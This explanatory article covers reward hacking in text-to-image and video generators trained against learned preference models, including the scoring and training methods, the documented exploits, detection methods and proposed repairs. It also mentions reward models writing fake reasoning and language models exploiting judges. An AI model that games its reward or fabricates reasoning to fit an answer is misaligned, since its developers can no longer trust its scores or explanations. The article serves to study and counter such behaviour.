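# Reward hacking in learned preference models for image and video generation, and how far reasoning caps and conservative objectives restrain it

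## What is a visual preference model, and how are generators trained against one?

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture or a video clip. Developers first train them on a very large set of captioned images or videos. This training teaches a generator more about what pictures look like than about which pictures people want. Developers therefore often add a second stage, called post-training, in which they adjust the generator towards results that people prefer.

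Human judges cannot keep up with this second stage. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the generator made 1,152 images per round for 150 rounds, so roughly 170,000 images needed a score. The usual solution is a second network, called a preference model or reward model, that has learned from past human choices. It takes a prompt and a candidate image and returns a number. Post-training changes the weights of the generator, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, so that this number goes up.

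The reward model's score only approximates what people like. With enough training against that score, a generator can start to produce images that the model scores too highly, such as pictures full of garbled lettering. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### From votes to a score

Visual preference models learn from people's choices between images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again. Their training set held 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to rank images that several generators had made from the same prompt, which yielded 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images. Ban and colleagues had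 around 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare the outputs of competing models blind.

None of these votes puts a number on an image. To get one, most preference models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every image has a hidden score, and that the chance of someone preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of image $x$ under prompt $y$, with $x^w$ for the image the voter chose and $x^l$ for the one the voter rejected. Then

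$$P(x^w \succ x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,y)-r(x^l,y)\big), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choices people really made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x^w,y)-r(x^l,y)\big)\big]$$

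If the network gives image A a score of 2 and image B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the network predicts that 73% of voters would choose A. If the voter chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the voter chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap much more strongly. Kirstain and colleagues handle a tie by setting the target at fifty-fifty, which pulls the two scores together.

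Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The gap between two scores reflects how much people agree. If voters split seven to three over a pair, the loss is smallest at a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. If they are unanimous, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. The loss therefore doesn't define a score at which an image is good enough, which is awkward because a generator is later trained to maximise that score.

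The resulting scores predict new votes only moderately well. Kirstain and colleagues' model, PickScore, reached 70.5% on held-out comparisons, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half credit for some ties). They call this superhuman, but the experts had not written the prompts and did not know what the users had in mind. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 65.1% for its model, about the rate at which its annotators agreed with one another. People disagree most when the images are close in quality. Wu and colleagues' contractors agreed 93% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. In post-training, the reward model has to rank images that one generator made for one prompt, which is presumably more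 like the second, harder comparison.

### Kinds of reward model

The networks that produce the score have changed more than the loss has. The early ones build on CLIP, a network with one encoder for images and one for text that maps both into the same space. PickScore takes the inner product of the two resulting vectors and scales it by a learned constant. Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 is also CLIP with further training on human choices. ImageReward is usually grouped with these, although Xu and colleagues built it on a related network, BLIP, and added a few layers that output a single number. These early models are now mostly out of use, but Ban and colleagues still trained generators on PickScore in 2026.

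Later reward models start from a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Some add a scoring head (or regression head), a small layer that turns the model's internal features into one number. *HPSv3* (2025) does this with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and attaches an uncertainty to the score, since annotators make mistakes and disagree. Ban and colleagues put a single linear layer on Qwen3.6-27B. According to *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Bradley-Terry training on pairs was still largely unexplored for video reward models at the start of that year.

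Another way is to drop the scoring head and take the reward from the model's word probabilities. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show a vision-language model two images for the same prompt, ask whether one is better than the other, and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the reward. They argue that a scoring head clashes with next-word prediction, the task the model was originally trained on. They also argue that a scoring head is easier to exploit, which is a separate and less settled claim. They blame the Bradley-Terry loss for the clash too, which is odd because the choice of loss is separate from how the score is read, and a RewardDance variant that scores one image at a time takes its reward from the probability of "yes" while training mainly on that loss.

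A reasoning reward model writes an assessment of the image or pair before giving its verdict, so the score can depend on what it has written. In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues trained the model on some examples with the reasons before the answer and others with the answer first. They used the answer-first form to train generators because it was faster. In that form, the reasons come after the score and can't affect it, though training on them may still have changed the model's weights. In use, RewardDance is therefore a token-probability scorer.

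### How a generator builds an image in steps

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models start from random noise and remove it gradually. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, give the recipe for the common "rectified flow" version. Take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $x_1$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network takes the mixture $x_t$ as input and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from image to noise. Generation starts at $t=1$ with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the direction and the sample moves a small distance the opposite way, until $t=0$. With FLUX.2, an open-weight generator, Ban and colleagues used 50 steps for finished images and 10 during training. The early steps determine the layout, and later steps fill in the detail.

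In a flow model this path is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Diffusion models usually add a little fresh noise at each step, which matters for reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to train on a score

Unlike a human rating, a reward model's score can be differentiated, because the model is a neural network. Training can therefore calculate how the score would change with each small change to the image, and carry that gradient back to the generator's weights while the reward model stays fixed. Xu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning). They noticed that, over a run of 40 denoising steps, ImageReward's scores did not separate good images from bad before about step 15 and did so reliably only after step 30. So ReFL runs the generator without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and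 40, takes one more step with gradients on, predicts the final image from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the prediction and that one step. Using only the last step made training unstable. They also mixed in the original pre-training loss to prevent rapid overfitting.

DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), sends the reward's gradient back through the entire sampling run, and its variants use less compute by sending it back through only the last few steps. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reviews experiments on Stable Diffusion in which DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did. When the reward is imperfect, DRaFT can also exploit its errors faster, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the score.

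Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. It therefore also works with rewards that have no usable gradient, such as a program that counts objects, and it suits reasoning reward models, where sampling words one at a time interrupts the gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which treats denoising as a chain of decisions. The situation at each point is the prompt $c$, the step number and the half-finished image $x_t$; the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$; the reward arrives only at the end. The gradient that DDPO follows is

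$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

In words: make every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely, in proportion to the score.

This needs steps that have probabilities, and a deterministic flow model has none to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaced the deterministic path with a random one. It adds noise at each step and corrects the step's direction so that the overall distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. *DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month, applied the same idea to both diffusion and flow models, for images and video. *DanceGRPO* claims to have been first, but *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits *Flow-GRPO* and counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since.

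The "GRPO" in these names is group relative policy optimisation, which its inventors designed for language models. The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each image's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes the steps that produced images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Four images with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with scores of 2.51, 2.52, 2.53 and 2.54 have the same advantages, even though they are nearly tied, because the calculation divides by the spread of the scores.

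GRPO has two brakes. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of any step by more than a set fraction in one update. The other is the KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from a reference model, normally the generator as it was before post-training. Leaving out the clipping, the generator's objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

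Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the outputs of the current generator $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. When both models take random steps with the same amount of noise, the penalty for a step is the squared distance between their predictions, divided by twice the noise variance. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on distance, it is the same for a real improvement as for an equally large move that exploits the reward model's errors.

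Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, a newer, related method that also uses group-relative scores and needs no gradient from the reward model. It adjusts the generator's predicted directions without using a random path. They set the KL weight to 0.0001 for FLUX.2.

### Proxy, gold and over-optimisation

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective $r^*$, which is what people want, from the proxy $\tilde r$, which is the score used in training. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score may no longer track quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

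Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without the improvement that the score is meant to measure. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, reserving the term for cases where the score rises and people find the images worse. The wider definition is more useful, and it also covers images that merely fail to improve. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which reward hacking shows, when the score still rises but true quality has stalled or begun to fall.

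Neither one shows up on the training curve, because it plots only the proxy, which looks fine. Detecting them takes a gold measure, a separate judgement that stands in for true quality and was not used to train the generator. Human votes are the obvious choice, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute reward models held out of training or a large commercial vision-language model as judge.

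In a recent example, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, once with their Arena model and once with PickScore. In both runs the reward kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. They measured quality by how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's vision-language model, preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's, so 50% means no change. The best checkpoint of the Arena run reached 50.7%, and the PickScore run was below 50% from the first checkpoint they evaluated. On faithfulness to the prompt, both runs were below 50% and falling, even while the Arena run roughly matched the original generator on looks.

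That pattern is clear, but the gold measure is itself a model. When GPT-5.4 judged the same comparison, the order reversed, with 41.7% for the Arena run and 51.7% for the PickScore run. The confidence intervals are narrow enough that the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The two judges weigh things differently. People voted only on the later models, which Ban and colleagues had trained on a mixture of rewards, so there are no human votes to show how bad the preference-only runs were. Among those later models, the best version of FLUX.2 gained 69 points on Arena's rating scale. All the training results also come from a single random seed.

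### Two trainings, two learners

In the setup described so far, the reward model is already trained and frozen, and the generator is trained on its scores. The generator can hack the reward by producing images that score well but look no better, and someone has to look at the images to detect this.

A reasoning reward model can itself be trained with reinforcement learning before it is used to train a generator. Both stages often use the same group-relative method, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. In the first stage, the reward model receives a pair of images on which people have already voted. It writes several assessments, each ending in a verdict, and earns a reward when the verdict matches the vote. The model can exploit this rule because, with only two images to choose from, a nonsensical assessment still ends in the right verdict about half the time and earns the full reward.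 Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the general problem in language models, which may guess, or invent reasoning to go with an answer they reached some other way, when training rewards only a checkable final answer. A network trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method can also learn bad shortcuts from votes, but it produces no written reasoning to fake.

Developers can respond by adding a reasoning bonus, which is extra reward for reasoning that is present, useful or consistent with the verdict. The bonus is also a proxy, so a reward model can learn to write whatever earns it. Capping the bonus during the reward model's training discourages this. Two other restraints apply during the generator's training. One limits how far the written reasoning can move the final score. The other, a conservative objective, lowers the generator's reward where several reward models disagree.

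A reward model that finishes its own training with honest reasoning and better accuracy may still fail when it is used to train a generator. It was tested on images similar to those people voted on, but thousands of training updates then push the generator's output toward images unlike them.

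## What do generators do when they exploit a preference model?

Generators trained on different rewards go wrong in different ways, so it helps to train one generator on several rewards separately and compare the results. Hong, Kao and colleagues did this with Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, much as a language model writes text, whereas diffusion and flow models produce an image by removing noise.

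### Training on one reward at a time

Each run used one of three rewards and was planned to last about 3,000 steps. HPS, the CLIP-based score from *Human Preference Score v2*, represents models of general human preference. Grounding DINO is an object detector, and its reward is high when it finds the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores during training, including these three.

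Each run raised its own reward. The HPS run also raised the Aesthetic Score, a separate predictor of how attractive an image is, but its images got clearly worse at containing the right objects and matching the prompt. In the Grounding DINO and ORM runs, HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA (a measure of technical image quality) all fell. PickScore, VQAScore (which measures the match to the prompt) and UnifiedReward (which covers both quality and match) showed no steady rise in any run. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards.

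The generated images are consistent with the quantitative results. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and strong colours that became unrealistically oversaturated. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM reduced variety and produced plain scenes with the named object in the middle. These scenes presumably make the object easy to detect.

Not all of this is reward hacking in the sense used here. An object detector doesn't measure attractiveness, so images trained on that reward could have become less attractive simply because attractiveness wasn't rewarded. Some of the gain may even be real, because when Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Janus-Pro-7B, training on Grounding DINO also raised ORM's score. The HPS run is a clearer case of reward hacking, because HPS should reflect what people want overall, and people presumably want the objects they asked for.

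The generators deformed objects and bodies in every run, including one that combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a blind spot that all the rewards share, and they built a test to check that claim.

### Can the scorers tell a clean image from a flawed one?

The test has 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, and human annotators judged one to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer earns 1 if it rates the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it rates the flawed image higher. Accuracy is the average over all pairs.

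| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

A tie earns half a point, so a scorer that tied on every pair would reach 0.5, the same accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a scorer often ties or guesses. Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs but ranked 46 of the other 59 correctly. HPS never tied, and its 108 correct answers out of 202 are consistent with guessing. The Aesthetic Score did worse, ranking the flawed image first 118 times. Chance alone would produce 118 or more such errors only about 1% of the time, so training on this score may favour artifacts.

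If a preference model's accuracy at spotting deformed objects is near chance, training on it can reinforce them even though the model doesn't favour them. Suppose an update makes the colours more vivid and also bends the handle of a racket. The HPS score goes up for the colours and, on average, doesn't come down for the handle, so group-relative training makes both changes more likely.

Hong and colleagues give an example with the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, 1.0 to 0.60, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9, so none of the three rewards would have pushed the generator towards the clean image.

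The test is rough because the two images in the example differ in more than their artifacts. Ranking the flawed one first may have been reasonable, perhaps because its handbag really was on the left. A preference model is also meant to predict an overall choice, and a small deformity is one of several considerations in that choice. Still, artifacts are detectable, since a scorer that Hong and colleagues built to detect them reached 0.80 on the same test.

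### Unrequested people and a drift towards anime

The reward models described so far score finished pixels. Most diffusion and flow generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent directly, without the decoder. It adds a scoring head to the internal features of a pretrained diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It first mixes a set amount of noise into the latent, because diffusion models learn from noisy inputs. Across four test sets, it predicted human choices 71.5% of the time, against 74.8% for HPSv3, and it halved the peak memory needed for a ReFL training step.

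Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward with a fast variant of Flow-GRPO, and held out PickScore as the gold measure. Both scores rose early in training. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, and the DiNa-LRM score fluctuated or leveled off. Sample images from step 780 show two exploits. In one, the generator added people to scenes whose prompts hadn't asked for any, which Liu and colleagues attribute to DiNa-LRM's tendency to score images with people higher. In the other, it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic one. They present both as representative examples and don't report how often either occurs.

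Images of people also appear when generators exploit HPSv3, a pixel-based model. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that training on HPSv3 raised the score partly through attractive, human-centred images that missed details of the prompt. HPSv3 and the latent model DiNa-LRM learned from the same collection of human votes, HPDv3. The preference for people may therefore come from the votes rather than from how either model processes images, although the evidence for each model is only a handful of pictures.

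*DiT-Reward* (2026) supports this with a direct comparison. It presents another reward model built on a diffusion model, and trains generators on that model and on HPSv3 with matched Flow-GRPO settings. Reward hacking appeared at a similar stage in both runs, around step 1,020. Step counts can't be compared across these studies because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but within this one the latent reward was no better or worse than HPSv3 at preventing hacking.

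In their survey, Wang and colleagues collect reports of other exploits, including fine grid patterns across the image, lopsided faces and entirely blank pictures. Rewards for legible text have led generators to cover the scene in huge lettering. Video generators have produced blurred frames and motionless clips. A motionless clip makes sense as an exploit if the reward mostly reflects how good each frame looks, because a still picture has no motion errors.

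### When all the images start to look alike

A generator can also produce images that each look acceptable on their own but are too similar to one another. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The generator keeps producing a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, such as one face, one glossy style or one bright exposure, even when the prompt asks for something else.

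To measure the collapse they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts in four equal groups:

- Identity prompts ask for portraits, and vary the age, ethnicity, gender and a physical feature such as arched eyebrows.
- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo or Pointillism.
- Layout prompts ask for between two and five of some everyday object.
- Tonal prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation, as in "dimly lit".

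Each group has its own metric. For identity, a face-recognition network turns each of the $N$ generated faces into a vector $v_i$, and the Identity Divergence Score is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{IDS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

In spite of its name, a lower IDS means more varied faces.

To compute Artistic Style Coverage (ASC), Chen and colleagues match each generated image to the painting closest to it in style from a large collection of real paintings, and count how many different paintings are matched. From that count they estimate what share of the collection would be matched with unlimited images, then divide by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A generator as varied as real art would score 1.

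The Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) compares several images made from one prompt. Grounding DINO draws a box around each object, and SDI is 1 minus the average overlap of the boxes between images. The Photographic Variance Score (PVS) is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an earlier relative of FLUX.2, on HPS-v2.1, an updated version of HPS, using several methods. D2-Align is their own method. The table gives results for HPS-v2.1 alone. The GenEval benchmark checks whether images match the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

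| Measure | Original FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D2-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 | 1.533 | 1.771 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| IDS (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
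| ASC | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| SDI | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| PVS | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

The two GRPO methods raised the training reward most and lost the most variety. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three quarters and tonal variety by more than half. In the sample images, both methods produced nearly the same face in portraits that should have shown different people, and did not follow prompts for dark or black-and-white pictures.

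People also noticed the loss of variety. In a study with 20 evaluators and 80 sets of images, Chen and colleagues asked which model best delivered the variety that the prompts requested. For tone, evaluators chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the original 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

However, the metrics measure spread without checking that each image has the property specified in its prompt, and SDI counts some mistakes as variety. If one image has three boats and the next has four, the extra boat has nothing to overlap with, so the layouts count as more different, although at least one image has the wrong number of boats. This doesn't undermine the finding of collapse, because the GRPO runs scored low in spite of it, but it makes small gains on SDI hard to interpret.

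### Correcting the direction of the reward

Directional Decoupling Alignment (D2-Align) tries to remove the bias from the score before the generator trains on it. The idea came from a case in which HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture, even though the prompt had asked for a minimalist one. When Chen and colleagues added the word "realistic" to the prompt that the reward model reads, the score fell closer to human judgment.

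HPS-v2.1 compares an image vector with a text vector, as CLIP does, so adding a word moves the text vector. Chen and colleagues learn the movement directly instead of searching for good words. They introduce a vector $b_v$ of the same size as the text vector $e_{\text{text}}$ and compute

$$e_{\pm} = \mathrm{normalise}(e_{\text{text}} \pm b_v), \qquad \tilde e_{\text{text}} = e_{-} + \omega\,(e_{+} - e_{-})$$

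with $\omega = 1.5$. If we ignore the normalisation, this works out as $e_{\text{text}} + 2b_v$, the original text vector pushed some distance in a learned direction. The corrected reward is the similarity between the image and $\tilde e_{\text{text}}$.

Training has two stages. The first freezes the generator and trains $b_v$ for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected reward of the generator's own images. The second freezes $b_v$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

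The first stage finds whatever shift makes the original generator's images score best. It uses no human judgement, and its objective doesn't refer to gloss or overexposure, so it isn't obvious why it should find the reward model's bias. The corrected reward may work partly as an anchor, since it favours images like those the generator already made. Chen and colleagues describe it as suppressing the reward model's bias. The two accounts may overlap, because the images that exploit HPS look unlike the original generator's.

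In the table, D2-Align raised the training reward less than the GRPO methods did, but it improved on the original FLUX on ImageReward, PickScore and all four diversity measures. Its GenEval score still fell, from 0.663 to 0.636. In a separate study, 20 evaluators chose the best of five images for each of 100 prompts. D2-Align won 48.2% of the overall choices, where an even split would give 20%. Its lead was much larger on detail (61.7%) than on colour (29.0%).

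Some of D2-Align's advantage, however, may come from stopping early. Its generator trained for 20 steps, while the GRPO generators trained for 300. The amount of training per step differs between methods, but SRPO also trained for 20 steps and avoided most of the collapse.

In a better test, Chen and colleagues ran DanceGRPO with its original settings and changed only the reward, using the $b_v$ they had already learned. ASC rose from 0.130 to 0.205, IDS fell from 0.348 to 0.278, and GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641, so the correction clearly changes the outcome. But HPS-v2.1 rose only to 0.319, barely above the original generator's 0.310. A plain DanceGRPO run stopped at the same score might have kept just as much variety. That comparison is needed to tell whether the benefit comes from the direction of the correction or from its mildness.

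### What each way of detecting exploitation can miss

Held-out scorers are the easiest check to run and can be used at every checkpoint, but they fail when they share the trained scorer's biases. In Chen and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, ImageReward rose slightly and PickScore hardly moved, while most of the variety in style disappeared. Anyone watching only those two scores would have concluded that training was going fine. GenEval, which relies on object detection rather than a model of human preference, fell sharply. This suggests that a held-out scorer should be a different kind of scorer from the trained one.

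Large models used as judges have the same problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language models that had learned to exploit a judge. These models got worse on benchmarks in their own field, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The suggested explanation is that the exploits also suited that second judge. This hypothesis is about text models, but it could apply equally to images.

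Outside judges can also contradict each other, as they did over Ban and colleagues' preference-only runs and Hong and colleagues' HPS runs. Hong and colleagues scored their trained generators on WISE, which uses GPT-4o as the judge, and on EvalAlign, which uses fine-tuned vision-language models. For Janus-Pro-1B, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after HPS training, and its rating for consistency with the prompt also rose, but EvalAlign's faithfulness score slipped from 0.764 to 0.757. For the 7B model, scores from both judges fell, with GPT-4o's realism rating dropping from 0.547 to 0.475. The scores alone don't show whether the small model was weak enough for HPS training to improve many of its images even as it deformed others, or whether GPT-4o scores vivid pictures leniently even when they are distorted.

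Human comparison is the most direct check, but what it misses depends on what people are shown. In Chen and colleagues' first study, evaluators saw one image per method for each prompt. They could notice a loss of detail this way, but not that a method draws the same face every time, so a second study with sets of images was necessary. Drift is also hard to see in a single image. An anime picture of a castle looks fine by itself, and only seems odd next to what the original generator made from the same prompt. Ban and colleagues make this distinction in their automatic checks, where unrequested garbled text is visible in a single image but detecting drift requires a comparison with the frozen original. People may also share the preference model's weaknesses. If HPS learned its preference for strong colour from human votes, more quick votes could endorse the same oversaturation.

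Diversity metrics detect collapse, which the other checks tend to miss, but they are a poor measure of quality. A generator that deformed every object in a different way would still score well. A lower score doesn't always indicate a problem either, because preference training should make some outputs rarer. For example, a generator that stops producing muddy, underexposed pictures will lose some tonal variety.

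Reward variance, the spread of the trained scorer's values across a batch of outputs, takes almost no effort to monitor, and the RewardDance experiments use it as a sign of hacking. A shrinking spread can mean that the generator has collapsed onto one high-scoring pattern, that the images have all become good, or that the scorer can no longer tell them apart. A wide spread doesn't rule out hacking, because the variance is calculated entirely from the scores of the model being exploited. A generator that adds an unrequested person to every scene could keep the spread wide, since the rest of each picture still varies.

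## Why does training find the preference model's errors?

The same few exploits turn up across different generators and reward models, so something in the training procedure probably causes them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same run.

### Picking the highest score also picks the largest error

Suppose a generator makes several equally good images for one prompt, and the reward model gives each one its true score plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring image then ranks first only because of its error. Its score is too high by about 1.03 on average when there are 4 images and by about 1.77 when there are 16.

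Real images do differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly deserved. If quality and error are independent and normal, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of the lead that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Half of an image's lead in score reflects better quality when quality and error vary equally, but only a fifth does when the standard deviation of quality is half that of the error. The images in a training group all come from one generator and one prompt, so their quality may not vary much to begin with, and it varies less if the outputs grow more alike.

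The ImageReward experiments of Xu and colleagues show something similar with real pictures. Without training the generator, they used a reward model to select the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Selecting with ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, while selecting with PickScore raised it only to 0.70. But people preferred the selected images to ordinary ones at nearly the same rate in both cases, 73.3% with ImageReward and 72.2% with PickScore. Selection clearly helped with either model, but about half of the rise in ImageReward's own score had almost no counterpart in what people preferred. This is a rough estimate, since a win rate doesn't rise in proportion to quality.

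Group-relative training selects in a similar way at every update, because the top-scoring image in a group gets the largest advantage. It can build only on errors that recur, and a reward model's errors do. If the model overrates saturated colours in one image, it will probably overrate them in the next, so each update can make them more common. If each error were random and unrelated to the image's content, making the top-scoring image more likely would not raise the next group's scores.

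Training also gradually leads the generator to produce images unlike those that people voted on, where no votes have corrected the reward model's errors. The reward model will score some of these images too low and others too high, and training moves the generator away from the underrated images and further towards the overrated ones. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues describe a method called GARDO that is based on the same idea and assumes that hacking often happens in "blind spots" where the reward model is uncertain.

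If this account is right, a more accurate reward model should be harder to exploit. *HPSv3* reports a test of this that used DanceGRPO, with the same default settings, to train generators on each of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. All four rewards improved the images, and the HPSv3 run showed less hacking. But the developers were judging their own model, and in the DiT-Reward experiments generators eventually hacked HPSv3 too.

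### Steep reward surfaces

A change to an image's pixels that nobody would notice can completely change a classifier's answer. Researchers usually find such changes, called adversarial attacks, by following the classifier's gradient. ReFL and DRaFT similarly follow the reward model's gradient, but they use it to change the generator's weights. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) argues that reward hacking under these methods is a form of adversarial attack. Where the reward surface is steep, a tiny change to an image raises its score a lot, so the generator can gain reward without making a visibly better picture.

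They measure steepness by how far the score can fall within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Finding the exact minimum would take a lot of computation, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ directly against the gradient and uses the score there. For small $\rho$, the score falls by about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

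Kim and Sim then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the steepness of the surface around the generated images. As it got steeper, two held-out scores got worse, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the measurements come from successive points in training, and two quantities that both drift during a run will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

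Their repair, RSA-FT, is a better test. It replaces the score of an image with the lowest score nearby:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right) \;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$$

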